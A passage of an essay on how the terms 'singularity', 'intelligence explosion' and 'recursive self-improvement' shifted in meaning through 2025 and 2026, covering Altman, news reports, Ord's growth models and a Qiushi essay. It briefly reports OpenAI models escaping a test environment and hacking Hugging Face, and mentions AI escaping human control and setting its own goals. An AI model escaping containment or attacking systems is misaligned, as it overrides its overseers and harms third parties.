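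Altman also described AI's help with AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the beginning of Good's feedback loop. Such help might let people do a decade's research in a year, or even a month. Yet he called exponential progress "one smooth curve", as Kurzweil would. A decade of research in a month is 120 times the old pace. A curve can steepen that much and stay smooth, as Kurzweil's double exponential does, but he gave no reason to expect that it would.

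The magazine Fortune (2025) then changed the meaning again by explaining his "event horizon" as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. This replaced a limit on prediction with Good's mechanism.

In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Elon Musk wrote on X that he agreed the singularity had arrived.

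ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), both published on 27 July, explained "singularity" differently. The second report included an interview with Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group, who denied that the singularity had come and had his own idea of what it would involve.

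| Whose version | What the singularity is | Place in the 2007 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News | AI becomes able to improve itself, and progress is fast and hard to control | Intelligence explosion |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | AI surpasses humans | A premise of two schools |
| Jackson | An AI escapes control, sets its own goals and can sustain itself | None |
| Altman, as Quiroz-Gutierrez described him | A gradual change during which daily life still seems normal | Closest to accelerating change |
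| Kurzweil, as Quiroz-Gutierrez described him | An unmistakable break, after which nobody can predict technological progress | Event horizon |

In 2012 Muehlhauser wanted a new name partly because people heard "singularity" and thought of Kurzweil's smooth curves. Fourteen years later, the journalist in the last row associated Kurzweil with the opposite, a sudden break, and contrasted it with Altman's smooth transition.

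The futurist David Wood dealt with the confusion differently. In a chapter of *The Singularity Principles* that is also called *What is the Singularity?*, he called the confusion regrettable but kept the word, defining it as a radical discontinuity in human history, triggered by AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans". This is close to the Institute's original definition. It makes the word clear within his book, but not when readers see it elsewhere, such as in a newspaper.

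### Good's phrase among researchers

Researchers who studied the automation of AI research preferred "intelligence explosion". Forethought's William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse used it in the title of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and added the terms "technology explosion" and "industrial explosion" in the text. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". That title includes a specific year, although in 2007 Yudkowsky had associated precise dates with Kurzweil's school, and Good's argument contained none.

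The most prominent use came on 28 September 2026, from 22 authors including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, also signed, though Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that the authors wrote in a personal capacity. Several famous researchers had now signed a text that used "intelligence explosion", whereas in 2012 a LessWrong reader had imagined a famous researcher who didn't want the word "Singularity" next to their name.

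The definition had shifted, however. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, defined an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The cause is still Good's feedback loop, but the criterion is how fast AI progresses. A company with millions of copies of an AI no cleverer than its best researcher might meet this definition. In 2013 Yudkowsky had distinguished that kind of speed-up from an intelligence explosion.

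Chan and colleagues cited estimates that put *r*, the return to research effort, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If it stayed there and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They found mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent this, and judged that AI's help had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion. Two months after OpenAI's chief executive announced the singularity, its chief scientist put his name to a paper that placed the intelligence explosion in the future. The two men disagreed if "singularity" means what ABC News took it to mean, but they may not have if it means the gradual change Altman described.

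Clark used both vocabularies, and apparently did not find that "singularity" kept him from being taken seriously. The full title of his 26 May newsletter, *Import AI 458* (Clark 2026), includes the phrase "a singularity story", and he wrote in it that an AI able to develop its own successor would start a process of recursive self-improvement.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord credited Good with the phrase "intelligence explosion" and reserved "singularity" for a model in which some quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. He wrote that futurists often used the word "with an almost mystical undertone".

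His mathematics gives a reason for keeping the terms apart. In the equation that Sandberg used for the growth of knowledge, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord showed that other equations behave differently. Let A be an AI system's capability and A′ its rate of growth. If A′ = A log A, the result is double exponential growth, as in Kurzweil's model, and A is finite at every date. With a starting value of 2, it falls between the other two kinds of growth:

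| Time | A′ = A | A′ = A log A | A′ = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 6.6 | Infinite since time 0.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 168 | |
| 3 | 40 | 1.1 million | |

The middle case is explosive by any ordinary standard but has no singularity. Ord also generalized Tyler's point about chip factories, arguing that no gains, however large, can produce a singularity unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero.

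Ord's second objection applies to much of the work with "intelligence explosion" in its title. In recent models, such as Davidson and Houlden's, A usually stands for efficiency. Greater efficiency provides more AI workers but not smarter ones, so Ord called the result a "labour explosion". He accepted such a model as a lower bound, since the workers could also make themselves smarter, but said an actual model of an intelligence explosion was still missing.

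Critics applied Good's phrase to accelerating change instead. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson put "Intelligence Explosion II" in the full title of a September post, *AI will not "launch" again* (Bryson, 2026). She suggested that one could date superintelligence from the beginning of writing, 10,000 years ago, with exponential growth in the human population as its effect.

### A warning in *Qiushi*

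The phrase, or one very like it, also appeared in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. In an essay on the global governance of AI published on 16 November 2026, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during a *zhineng baofa*, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the sentence eleven days later in a shorter piece by 是说新语 (2026), *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*.

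*Zhineng* means "intelligence", but *baofa* can mean a burst or outbreak as well as an explosion. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, translated *zhineng baofa* as "intelligence explosion" but noted that some Chinese readers understood it more loosely. Yu's August column (余, 2026), in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, uses the more literal *zhineng baozha* for a stage at which automated researchers make ten years of progress in one.

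The context favours Good's meaning. In the preceding paragraph, Qing Yuan wrote that advanced AI agents showed signs of continuous self-evolution, and the sentence is about what AI might become during the process, not about a growth curve. But the essay does not define the term or credit Good or anyone else.

jacquesthibs reported that Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay listed several risks, with existential risk coming after faked recordings of politicians and attacks on power grids. Qing Yuan asked for human control and emergency planning, but not a slowdown.

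Nothing in the essay connects it with MIRI. Yu's column does name its sources, including the American report *Situational Awareness* and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. This is only one column, but it shows one way the phrase could reach Chinese readers without going through the Institute.

### Who got the hearing

The largest public audience heard a third term, "self-improving superintelligence". On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of racing towards it. His post on X had 170 million views within days. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, called it the week that AI safety "hit the big time". Coxon was describing the danger that had concerned the Institute for years, but he had an insider's authority, which Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser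 would have lacked in 2012 whatever words they chose.

"Superintelligence" also appeared in writing on American strategy. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarised a paper by the research organisation RAND on how the United States could keep its advantage on "an uncertain path to superintelligence".

A different term, "recursive self-improvement", had caught on inside the companies. Ord cited Yudkowsky's work of 2001 for it. That makes it a better candidate than Good's phrase for a term that spread from the Institute, though a citation doesn't prove that Yudkowsky used it first. By November 2026 the heads of Chinese laboratories were discussing recursive self-improvement openly, and jacquesthibs reported that Tencent's chief AI scientist called it "a very plain idea". At OpenAI the term had been shortened to RSI. The programmer Simon Willison noticed two pieces about it from the company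 on the same day, one of which didn't explain what the letters stood for (Willison, 2026).
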